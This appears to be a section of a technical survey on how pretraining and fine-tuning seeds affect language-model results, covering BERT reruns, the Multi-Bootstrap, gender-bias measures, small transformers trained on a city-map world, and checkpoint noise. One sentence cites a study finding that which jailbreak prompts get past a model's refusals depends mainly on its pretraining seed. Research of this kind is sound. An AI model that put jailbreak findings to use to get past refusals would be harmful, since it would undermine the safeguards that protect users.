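The only measurement the two experiments share is BERT-Base on MNLI, where Zhong and colleagues found a pretraining share of about 20 percent and Sellam and colleagues found 35 percent. Zhong's group pretrained on shorter passages from a different collection of text, and made four passes through the fine-tuning data instead of three. They also counted whether answers were right, while Sellam's group counted whether answers were the same, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. So the share isn't fixed by the task and architecture, and a correction factor measured on one training recipe may be wrong for a similar one.

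Google's original BERT also looks unusual beside the 25 reruns. It did better than all of them on QQP and worse on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. On the newer version of SQuAD, the reruns scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval). The reruns followed a slightly different recipe, including twice as many training steps, and Sellam and colleagues think both chance and the recipe contributed to the differences. Researchers had used the original widely before anyone could compare it with reruns.

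### From single answers to whole scores

These shares all describe variation on individual questions, but people mostly report overall scores. Scores can vary much less, because changes on individual questions may cancel out. About one in ten MNLI answers changed between two of Zhong's BERTs, yet the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, because losses on some questions were mostly offset by gains on others.

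Changes that go in the same direction on every question don't cancel when answers are averaged into a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with a pretraining variance of 0.01 and a fine-tuning variance of 0.04, so that the pretraining share is 20 percent on every question. If fine-tuning seeds change answers independently for each question, while an unlucky pretraining seed makes every question harder at once, the fine-tuning seed gives the overall score a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the pretraining seed gives it one of 10 points. Fine-tuning seeds would then capture four fifths of the variance in individual answers but almost none of the variance in the score.

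Sellam and colleagues found that accuracy on the HANS questions where shortcuts mislead could vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Such variation is unsurprising on HANS, because its questions repeatedly test the same few shortcuts.

### Gender bias across pretraining seeds

The largest pretraining effect Sellam and colleagues measured was in gender bias. They trained models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each occupation, they measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the model's answers. They correlated those results with the proportion of women in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A correlation of 0 means the model's bias doesn't follow the make-up of the workforce, and higher values mean it does.

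Accuracy was similar for every pretraining seed, at 62.6 percent with a margin of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who had pretrained only one BERT could have reported almost no gender bias or a great deal of it, and the accuracy would not have indicated that another run would differ.

Sellam and colleagues had trained five pronoun models on each BERT, so they could check whether fine-tuning was responsible for the variation. They averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed, and these averages had a spread of 0.11. When they instead averaged random sets of five drawn from all the runs, the spread was only 0.05. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the two spreads would have been about equal. If the spreads are standard deviations, pretraining accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance, although the published figures are rounded and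 would also fit a share of about two thirds.

To confirm the result, they trained 25 more pronoun models on each of five of the BERTs. Four gave similar results, but the fifth had an average bias of 0.57, against 0.37 for the BERT they compared it with.

The way they trained these models probably explains part of the contrast with the other tasks. They froze BERT's weights and trained only a small two-layer network on top, so that network's seed could not change what BERT had learned. On MNLI and HANS, fine-tuning adjusted the whole model. Varying only the small network's seed takes even less compute than varying the seed of full fine-tuning, but it should be expected to miss more of the variation that rerunning pretraining would show.

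### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues also wanted to test a treatment for the bias, which meant deciding whether a difference between two sets of BERTs was larger than chance would produce. The seeds and the choice of test questions both contribute chance, and every model answers the same questions, so the scores aren't independent. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, handles both by resampling:

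1. Arrange the results in a table with a column for each pretraining seed and a row for each test item. Where a seed has several fine-tunings, average over them.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some seeds will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Compute the score of each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average over the columns.
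5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repeats.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average. Sellam and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact as the numbers of seeds and test items grow together. To compare two treatments, one computes the difference between them in every repeat. The p-value is the fraction of repeats in which that difference is in the opposite direction from the hypothesized one.

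Averaging over fine-tunings in the first step avoids counting 125 fine-tunings of 25 BERTs as 125 independent models. The method does not help a laboratory with only one pretraining run, because every draw would return the single column in its table, so the estimated uncertainty from pretraining would be zero.

The treatment randomly swapped male and female pronouns in the pretraining text. In a light version, Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each of the 25 BERTs on the altered text for another 50,000 steps, 2.5 percent of the original two million. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy hardly changed. Bias after treatment still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping considerably with the untreated models. But each treated model descended from an untreated one, so the method could draw the same seeds for both and compare each model with its own earlier version,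 which cancelled most of the variation between seeds.

They also pretrained 25 new BERTs on the altered text from the start. This is the real counterpart of their invented researcher's more thorough treatment. With 25 models on each side, the thorough treatment came out slightly better on average, at 0.192 against 0.256. Whether that difference is convincing depends on which sources of chance the test includes:

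| What the test resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds and occupations | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |

The p-value of 0.005 accounts only for chance in training. It suggests that more BERTs trained in these two ways would probably show the same difference on the same 60 occupations. But 60 occupations are a small sample, and the difference might disappear with a different 60, which is why the test that accounts for both sources of chance gives 0.132. The p-value of 0.053 accounts only for the choice of occupations, so it would be the right one for somebody who cared only about these particular BERTs. Leaving out either source of chance makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and even 25 pretraining runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 60 occupations.

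### Five BERT-Large models and eighteen measurements

D'Amour and colleagues had done a similar experiment a little earlier, as one of several case studies of underspecification. They pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task. This produced 100 models per task, as many as McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from a single pretraining run.

Two of the tasks tested for gender bias. In one, the model rates how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues compared its ratings of "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the gaps between the two ratings with employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. In the other task, the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Ordinary accuracy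 on the pronoun task stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent and was almost unrelated to bias.

For each measurement they report an F statistic, which compares the variance between the five pretraining groups with the variance within them. With 20 fine-tunings per group, (F − 1)/20 estimates the ratio of the pretraining variance component to the fine-tuning component, and we can calculate the pretraining share from that ratio. These are shares of the variance in whole scores, not in individual answers.

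| Measurement | F | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, same genres of text as in training | 1.71 | 3% |
| HANS accuracy | 4.95 | 16% |
| Sentence similarity, ordinary accuracy | 5.66 | 19% |
| Pronouns, gender bias | 7.91 | 26% |
| Sentence similarity, gender bias | 9.66 | 30% |
| Inference with numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% |
| MNLI accuracy, other genres of text | 20.18 | 49% |
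| Inference with added spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |
| Pronouns, ordinary accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |

A developer who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore underestimate the standard deviation by an amount that depends on the behaviour. The underestimate would be about 9 percent for HANS, a third for inference with spelling errors, and nearly half for accuracy on pronouns.

The order seems hard to predict. The two MNLI tests use the same task and the same fine-tuned models, and accuracy varied by about one point on each. They differ only in the genre of the test sentences, yet the share of the variance is 3 percent on one and 49 percent on the other. Stress tests are not consistently at the bottom of the table either. Ordinary accuracy on pronouns has the largest share, but all 100 models were within half a point of each other, so missing most of that variance would do no harm.

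Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate any of these shares precisely. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the HANS share is about 3 to 67 percent. The interval is 0 to 40 percent for MNLI on familiar genres and 44 to 95 percent for accuracy on pronouns. These last two intervals don't overlap, although they belong to the lowest and highest of 18 measurements, and D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the normal assumptions hold. The table is still good evidence that shares differ between behaviours.

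Sellam's group used the same pronoun sentences and found a pretraining share of at least two thirds for gender bias, against 26 percent for D'Amour's group. The two results may not really differ, because the interval around 26 percent runs from about 8 to 76 percent. If they do, one possible reason is that D'Amour's group fine-tuned the whole of BERT instead of freezing it, which would probably lower the share.

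### Finding what varies, and missing it

Fine-tuning seeds can be useful even when varying them gives the wrong size for the spread. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed how ratings differed among the 20 sentence-similarity models fine-tuned from a single pretrained BERT. The largest pattern accounted for 22 percent of the variation, and at its extremes it followed gender stereotypes. Some models treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", almost as contradictions, but others did not. A researcher with only that one BERT, and no prior interest in gender, could have learned from these models that the training recipe did not determine how far a model would follow such stereotypes.

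Some behaviour appears before any fine-tuning, so varying the fine-tuning seed can't show how much it changes between pretraining runs. D'Amour and colleagues gave their five pretrained BERTs a test called StereoSet, in which a model fills a gap in a text with a stereotyped, an unstereotyped or a nonsensical option. The overall score rewards models that avoid nonsense and don't favour stereotypes. The five models differed only in their pretraining seed, and their scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training text. The seed affected how often the models chose the stereotype more than it affected how well they avoided nonsense, which is the part of the test closest to what pretraining rewards.

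A single pretraining run can also turn out badly. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) compares five BERT variants that take pictures as well as text. The researchers pretrained each variant ten times, with one fine-tuning per run, and separately fine-tuned one pretrained copy of each variant ten times. Repeated fine-tuning gave an average standard deviation of 0.3 points on two tasks. But the first pretraining run of one variant, LXMERT, scored 62.5 on finding the right caption for a picture, 10 points below the average of its ten runs. Each run was fine-tuned only once on that task, so fine-tuning could have caused the low score, but a gap that large makes pretraining the likelier cause. LXMERT also learned more slowly than the other variants and probably hadn't finished improving, which may have made it unusually sensitive to the seed. These pretraining runs all started from the weights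 of an existing BERT, so they were not complete reruns, and starting from random weights might have produced even more variation.

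## 278 small transformers and the limits of fine-tuning seeds

Zhong and colleagues attributed only 14 percent of the variance in BERT-Large's individual MNLI answers to pretraining, so repeated fine-tuning showed most of the variation that complete reruns would. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park pretrained a tiny language model 278 times, changing only the pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each resulting model on the same new task. They found nearly the reverse, with performance on the hardest questions depending mostly on the pretraining seed. They then altered the models internally to find out why.

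### A world of numbered cities

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and current chatbots. They learn about an artificial world that Park introduced in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). In the version used here, the world is a map of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text consists of seven types of short coded statements calculated from the map, including distances, angles and areas. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two numbered cities. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer the map's layout from these statements.

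This setup has two advantages over real text. The researchers know the true map, so they can check what a model has learned of it, and pretraining takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. The model has six layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 1.6 million weights, compared with 340 million in BERT-Large.

For fine-tuning, Yang and Park chose a task that the pretraining text did not include. The model receives four cities and must output the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. They divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, and every fine-tuning example used four cities from the same group. The test mixed cities from both groups. The pretraining text had freely related cities across the two groups, so every model had been trained on the information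 it needed.

Random guessing would get 6 percent of the mixed questions right, and always giving the most common angle would get 10 percent. For comparison, Yang and Park also pretrained some models on text that never related the two groups, and these scored at most 20 percent. They therefore counted only scores above 20.5 percent as generalization.

### Similar losses, different abilities

The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs fell within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Of the 278 runs, 216 did not pass the 20.5 percent threshold. Another 47 were borderline, with scores up to 30 percent, and 15 scored 30 percent or more. Yang and Park call these 15 the good runs.

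A developer could not have identified the good runs by their loss. Runs with lower loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only −0.41. Two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were good, and 27 runs picked at random would include one or two.

Accuracy on the ordinary held-out test, which uses new questions within a single group, was not a much better predictor of accuracy on mixed questions. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.51, but the median run scored 89 percent on the ordinary test, and most runs scored near the maximum whether or not they generalized to mixed questions.

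To rule out the remaining differences in loss as an explanation, Yang and Park compared the runs at the checkpoint where each first reached a chosen loss. 266 runs had a usable checkpoint at or near that loss. After fine-tuning for half the usual time, these checkpoints still scored between 8 and 45 percent, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. The runs had taken between 230,000 and 656,000 steps to reach the chosen loss, with the slowest getting there only near the end of pretraining. For many runs, good or bad luck was therefore largely settled well before pretraining finished, and later checkpoints of the same run would share it.

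Good runs were also rare enough that a few reruns could easily miss them. At a rate of 15 in 278, three pretraining runs have a 15 percent chance of including at least one good run, and it takes 13 runs to reach an even chance.

### Seven pretraining runs with fourteen fine-tunings each

These scores all came from a single fine-tuning seed. To see how much that seed mattered, Yang and Park took seven of the pretrained models and fine-tuned each with 14 different data orders. The table gives accuracy on the mixed questions, in percent:

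| Original score of the pretraining run | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| 30 to 40 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| 20.5 to 30 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| 20.5 to 30 | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| 20.5 to 30 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
| 20.5 or less | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 20.5 or less | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

Only the three borderline pretraining runs produced fine-tuned models on both sides of the threshold. A developer who had one of the two poor runs could fine-tune it 14 times, never score above 9.8 percent, and conclude that the recipe can't produce a model that does this task. With the best run, they would conclude that it reliably does. The spread in scores across fine-tuning runs also depended on the pretrained model, ranging from about 3 points to more than 21.

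The borderline runs also suggest that luck in fine-tuning affected which of the 278 runs counted as good. One borderline run typically scored 12.9 percent but reached 30.8 percent with one seed, which would have put it among the good runs.

Yang and Park attribute 89.9 percent of the variance in this grid to the pretraining seed. The figure is a variance component, and it follows from their F statistic of 125 in the same way as the BERT shares, with 14 fine-tunings per pretraining run:

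$$\frac{(125-1)/14}{(125-1)/14+1} = \frac{8.86}{9.86} \approx 0.899$$

But this share is too high for the recipe as a whole, because the seven runs were chosen to cover the full range of scores. Two of the seven were good runs, compared with about one in 19 overall. Oversampling the extremes inflates the variance between runs.

They repeated the analysis with 43 pretraining seeds drawn at random and ten fine-tunings of each. The pretraining share fell to 73.6 percent. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 64 to 82 percent, but the scores are probably too skewed for that interval to be exact.

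In the random sample, the standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tunings of the same run. Together these give about 4.2 points for complete reruns, so repeating only the fine-tuning would typically show half the true spread. The way the seven runs in the table were chosen increased both figures. Their medians have a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than three times the figure for random runs. Their fine-tuning spread is roughly double, because three of the seven are borderline runs, which make up only a sixth of the total.

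### Copying a model's internal map

Each layer of a transformer represents every piece of a text as a list of numbers, 128 of them in these models. Yang and Park could draw each model's map of the cities from the numbers the fifth layer produced, and the maps differed markedly between pretraining seeds. The differences appeared early in pretraining and persisted. Park had earlier found that such representations hardly changed after about the first 15 percent of training.

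Yang and Park suspected that a model's map determines how well it generalizes after fine-tuning. They first tested this in a separate version of the setup by adding each city's true coordinates to the model's internal numbers throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent. When they gave each city the coordinates of some other city instead, accuracy stayed at 17 percent. So the improvement came from the correct geometry, not just from giving every city a consistent label.

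They then tried to move a good map from one run to another. One of the three best runs served as the teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They continued each recipient's pretraining on ordinary pretraining text, with a loss that pulled its fifth-layer numbers towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

Here x is the text, θ is a model's weights, and h₅ is the list of numbers that the fifth layer outputs. The researchers then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with this pull still in place.

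For comparison, they copied the teacher's outputs instead, by training each recipient to give the same probabilities for the next character. The text, number of steps and fine-tuning procedure were the same. The results on mixed questions, in percent, were:

| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Copying the outputs with five times the weight | 11.0 | 10.4 |
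| Copying the teacher's representation | 28.0 | 27.1 |

Copying the teacher's outputs brought the recipients closer to the teacher in their predictions but did not give them the ability to answer mixed questions. A standard measure of the distance between the predictions fell by more than half, and agreement on the most likely next character rose from 81 percent to 83 or 84 percent.

This is good evidence that the representation is a cause of the differences between runs, but it may not be the only one. The recipients stayed well below the teacher, which scored over 40 percent. They also needed the teacher's pull during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed it after the first stage, one recipient reached 20 percent and then fell to 13, and the other reached only 10. Some of the gain may therefore come from the teacher guiding the fine-tuning.

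In a larger experiment, Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 teacher runs, one at a time, into the same poor recipient. The recipient's score had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's, but only when they measured the teacher under regularized fine-tuning, which penalizes a model for changing its representation. The sevenfold range that needed explaining was in the scores under ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains had a correlation of −0.21 with those scores.

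They propose that ordinary fine-tuning often damages the map. A model with a poor map can still learn the within-group questions by reshaping its representation, which would explain why nearly all runs passed the ordinary test. The weights changed least in the runs that generalized best, which fits this explanation. Under the penalty, within-group accuracy ranged from 10 to 86 percent instead of clustering near the maximum, and most of the runs that did well on this measure also generalized. If they are right, a run's score after ordinary fine-tuning depends on both the quality of its map and how much of the map survived.

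### What fine-tuning and sampling cannot reach

Fine-tuning was more limited in the models whose pretraining text never related the two groups of cities. None of 30 fine-tuning runs took such a model past 20.5 percent. After pretraining, Yang and Park also tried training the models on statements that related the two groups before teaching them the angle task, but none of 25 runs passed the threshold. Copying a good run's representation into one of these models raised it to 32 percent, so the network could hold a joint map. The models differed in pretraining text and not just in seed, but the result shows that fine-tuning may fail to produce a behaviour that the same network could have had after another pretraining run.

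In these experiments, output copying brought a poor run's output probabilities closer to a good run's but did not improve its ability to generalize after fine-tuning. Repeated sampling estimates those same probabilities more precisely as the number of samples grows. More samples of ordinary text from a poor run would therefore be unlikely to show that another run could have learned the task properly.

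The recipients still disagreed with the teacher on about one character in six, and Yang and Park matched outputs only on pretraining text. Samples from other prompts might reveal more. Sampling also directly measures what a finished model does now, though not what it or a rerun would do after more training.

### Looking for good runs in advance

Yang and Park tested whether a lucky pretraining seed owes its score to its starting weights or its data order. They took ten seeds, combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's high score did not carry over with either part. Its original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score for its weights under other data orders, and 0.02 with the average for its data order under other weights.

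The best of the ten seeds had scored about 41 percent. Its starting weights averaged 15 percent with other orders, and its order averaged 18 percent with other starting weights. The best new combination scored 36 percent, though the two seeds it came from had scored 30 and 25 percent. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so individual results are uncertain, but a developer apparently can't save a lucky set of starting weights and reuse it.

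Testing the pretrained models found more of the good runs. Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park gave each model 2,500 angle questions and recorded its internal numbers at the point where the answer should begin. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula for estimating the correct angle from those numbers. Seven of the 27 runs where the probe worked best were good, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the other eight of the 15 good runs were outside this group. Choosing by loss found two good runs, and the probe's advantage over it could be luck.

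Simpler descriptions of the map's geometry barely predicted generalization, with correlations no stronger than 0.16, so Yang and Park know that the representation matters but not which of its properties does. Within-group accuracy under regularized fine-tuning was a much better predictor, ranking a run that generalized above one that didn't about 95 percent of the time, without using any mixed questions. Such tests could help a developer choose among several pretraining runs. A developer with only one run might learn whether it was lucky, but not how much other runs would differ.

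### The same experiment with Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models trained on ordinary text. Reruns described in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gave them ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters.

The new task involved 400 invented people living in 60 invented cities in 20 invented countries. The fine-tuning text included which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. It also included questions about which country a person lived in, but only for 240 of the people. The test questions were about the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Guessing would be correct 5 percent of the time.

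After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across the ten smaller models and from 30 to 54 percent across the ten larger ones. These ranges are much narrower than the sevenfold range among the city models. Each model had only one fine-tuning run, so the ranges also include random variation from fine-tuning and don't show how much of the spread comes from pretraining.

Copying a representation also worked here. The worst of the smaller models rose from 22 to 40 percent, but only to 26 percent when pulled towards its own original representation. Two of the larger models rose from 28 and 37 percent to around 50. Copying outputs raised agreement with the teacher to between 92 and 96 percent but left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The transfer worked only from layers near the end of the network. Yang and Park chose those layers, and a weaker pull, after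 an earlier attempt with the larger model failed.

Yang and Park chose teachers that did well under regularized fine-tuning, which limits what this replication can establish. Under ordinary fine-tuning, their top teacher among the larger models scored 30 percent, no better than the worst model it was meant to help. So representations in Pythia can carry an ability that copying outputs does not transfer, but it remains unclear how far they explain why some pretraining seeds do better than others under ordinary fine-tuning.

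### Why BERT looked different

The 14 percent for BERT and the 73.6 percent for the city models describe different behaviour. Zhong and colleagues measured single answers on an ordinary test, whereas Yang and Park measured whole scores on an out-of-distribution one. A poor map makes many mixed questions harder at once, so its effects don't cancel out in the score. D'Amour and colleagues also found that BERT's pretraining share varied widely between behaviours.

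An out-of-distribution test doesn't necessarily produce a large share, since their share for HANS was fairly small. The source of the ability may matter more. Fine-tuning on MNLI teaches a model much of what it needs for inference, as well as the shortcuts that HANS exposes. The mixed angle questions depend on a joint map of the cities, which a model has to learn in pretraining because the within-group examples do little to teach it.

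The difference in size may contribute, because the pretraining share on MNLI was lower in larger BERTs. But the share can be large in bigger models too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that, in models with a billion parameters, the prompts that get past a model's refusals depend far more on the pretraining seed than on the seed used for later training.

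The choice of seeds accounts for the rest of the contrast with the 89.9 percent figure, since the BERT studies did not select their pretraining runs by score. The difference matters to anyone hoping to correct for the missing reruns. To get from the standard deviation across fine-tunings to the one across complete reruns, one has to multiply by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\text{pretraining share}}}$$

This factor is 1.08 for a share of 14 percent, 1.95 for 73.6 percent and 3.1 for 89.9 percent.

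## Twenty one-billion-parameter runs compared with their own checkpoints

Comparing the checkpoints of one run takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining, because developers usually save checkpoints anyway. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, made the most direct comparison so far between checkpoints and real reruns. They work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which tests training data and methods on small models before using the best in large ones. They wanted to know which benchmarks they could trust for such decisions.

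A one-billion-parameter model was pretrained 20 times. Ten of the runs differed only in their starting weights, and the other ten only in their data order. Training took 23,000 GPU-hours, and about 160 checkpoints were evaluated per run.

### Four measures of noise

Heineman and colleagues calculated four kinds of noise for each benchmark:

- Starting-weight noise: average the scores of the last checkpoints within each of the first ten runs, then take the standard deviation of the ten averages.
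- Data-order noise: do the same for the other ten runs.
- Whole-run variation: take the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next over an entire run, and subtract the average improvement. A score that rose steadily would have a variation of zero.
- Checkpoint noise: take the standard deviation of the last n checkpoints of a single run.

They divided the standard deviations by the average score, so that they could compare benchmarks with different scales. If the last n checkpoints score m₁ to mₙ, with an average of m̄, the relative checkpoint noise is

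$$\frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

An average of 40 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4 points gives a relative noise of 1 percent.

Checkpoint noise correlated strongly with starting-weight noise (R² = 0.82), data-order noise (0.86) and whole-run variation (0.95), where R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Heineman and colleagues therefore used checkpoint noise in the rest of their work, since it requires no extra training. It does require extra evaluation, which can also take a lot of compute. All the evaluations in their study took 94,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as training the 20 models.

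### What the correlation shows

Each data point in these correlations is a benchmark. Benchmarks whose scores vary a lot across the late checkpoints of one run also tend to vary a lot across separate runs. A researcher with a single run can therefore use its late checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy.

Short tests tend to be noisy, but long ones can be too. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to write a benchmark of about 30,000 questions, and it had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

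The high R² values are less impressive than they look, because noise differs so much between benchmarks. For Ai2's public model OLMo 2 1B, relative checkpoint noise was 0.5 percent on HellaSwag and 54 percent on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Over a range that wide, checkpoint noise could differ from seed noise by a factor of two on many benchmarks and still correlate strongly with it. Dividing noise by the average score also raises the correlation, since both kinds of relative noise are large on benchmarks where a small model gets almost nothing right.

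Checkpoint noise was useful for choosing benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues took 25 models, each trained on different data, and divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the checkpoint noise. This ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variation in how well a benchmark's ranking of small models predicted its ranking of larger ones. Changing how a benchmark was scored could also improve it. On MBPP, a test of writing short programs, they replaced the share of working programs with a measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct program. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and the share of pairs of training datasets that ranked in the same order at 150 million parameters as at one billion rose from 68 to 95 percent.

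None of this requires checkpoint noise to be the right size, as long as it ranks the benchmarks correctly.

### Ten runs with seven billion parameters

Another set of reruns provides an independent check on the ranking of benchmarks. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. They averaged the standard deviation of the ten models' scores over 21 stages of training. The spread stayed fairly constant as the scores rose, which suggests it might also hold for models trained for longer.

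Heineman and colleagues published the checkpoint noise of OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size trained with a different recipe on about 19 times as much text. The table compares the two on the nine benchmarks they share. Both columns show the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | Ten seeds (Madaan and colleagues) | Last 30 checkpoints of one run (Heineman and colleagues) |
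|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| AGIEval (admission and licensing exams) | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 10.0 | 5.3 |

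The benchmarks are in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Someone planning the ten runs could have predicted which benchmarks would be noisiest from the checkpoints of this one unrelated model. HellaSwag was also relatively stable across the eight pretraining seeds of *Physics of Language Models*.

Seed spread and checkpoint noise agree less well in size. Seed spread is usually larger, and on TriviaQA it is nearly four times as large. But the models differ too much for these ratios to serve as correction factors. For example, the models with ten seeds averaged only 4 percent on GSM8K, which makes their relative spread look large.

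Madaan and colleagues also compared the seed spread with the 95 percent confidence interval that a researcher can calculate from one model to allow for the limited number of test questions. They conclude that the seed spread is generally well below this interval. However, they compare one standard deviation across seeds with a margin of about two standard deviations. When both are expressed as one standard deviation, the seed spread is larger on five of their 14 tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the seed spread is 0.23 points and the error from the limited number of questions is 0.14. An error bar based only on the number of questions can therefore be much too narrow for comparing training recipes.

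### Why checkpoints can give the wrong size

Let V be the variance of a late checkpoint's score across complete reruns, and let ρ be the correlation, across those reruns, between the scores of two late checkpoints from the same run. If the runs that are ahead at one checkpoint are usually still ahead at the next, ρ is high. The variance s² among the checkpoints of one run then comes out on average at

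$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = V(1-\rho)$$

Whatever the checkpoints have in common cancels, so if ρ is 0.75, they show only half the true standard deviation.

The published R² values aren't enough to determine ρ. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints of each run before measuring the noise between seeds. The variance of those averages is V(1/20 + 19ρ/20), according to Bouthillier and colleagues' formula for the mean of correlated scores. The table shows what different values of ρ would imply, assuming ρ is the same for every pair of checkpoints.

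| ρ | Checkpoint standard deviation as a share of the true one | Seed noise (after averaging) divided by checkpoint noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 3.01 |

If ρ were the same for every benchmark, seed noise would be a fixed multiple of checkpoint noise and R² would be 1, whatever the value of ρ. This is true even in the first row, where the runs have no lasting differences and the seed noise is just leftover checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues call checkpoint noise a reasonable estimate of the noise from training in general. Their correlations support using it to rank benchmarks by noise, but checking whether it is the right size requires the ratio between seed noise and checkpoint noise.

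Checkpoints saved close together have had little time to diverge. Late checkpoints are especially similar because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, towards the end of training. This doesn't remove any differences between separate runs, so checkpoint noise can shrink without the training recipe becoming more repeatable.

Progress during training instead increases the spread between checkpoints. If a score rises steadily by two points over the chosen checkpoints, the rise alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Using only the last few checkpoints reduces this effect, but those checkpoints are more alike.

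### How many checkpoints to use

Heineman and colleagues also offer advice on choosing n. They assume that the checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed, and ask how many are needed for the estimated standard deviation to be within one true standard deviation of the right answer, with 95 percent probability. This leads to the condition

$$P\big(\chi^2_{n-1} < 4(n-1)\big) > 0.95$$

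where χ² with n − 1 degrees of freedom describes how an estimated variance fluctuates. They report that the smallest n that satisfies it is 9. In fact n = 2 already does, with a probability of 95.4 percent.

The condition is too lenient because any estimate between zero and twice the true value satisfies it. Getting within 20 percent of the true value with 95 percent probability would take about 49 independent checkpoints.

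They then tested their advice on the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They drew random subsets and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. With 20 checkpoints, the two were within 20 percent of each other at least 95 percent of the time on most benchmarks. But close agreement was likely because each subset of 20 contained two thirds of the checkpoints it was compared with. Twenty new, independent checkpoints would come within 20 percent of the true value only about 78 percent of the time. The random subsets were also spread over the whole period, whereas a researcher who uses the last five checkpoints gets consecutive ones.

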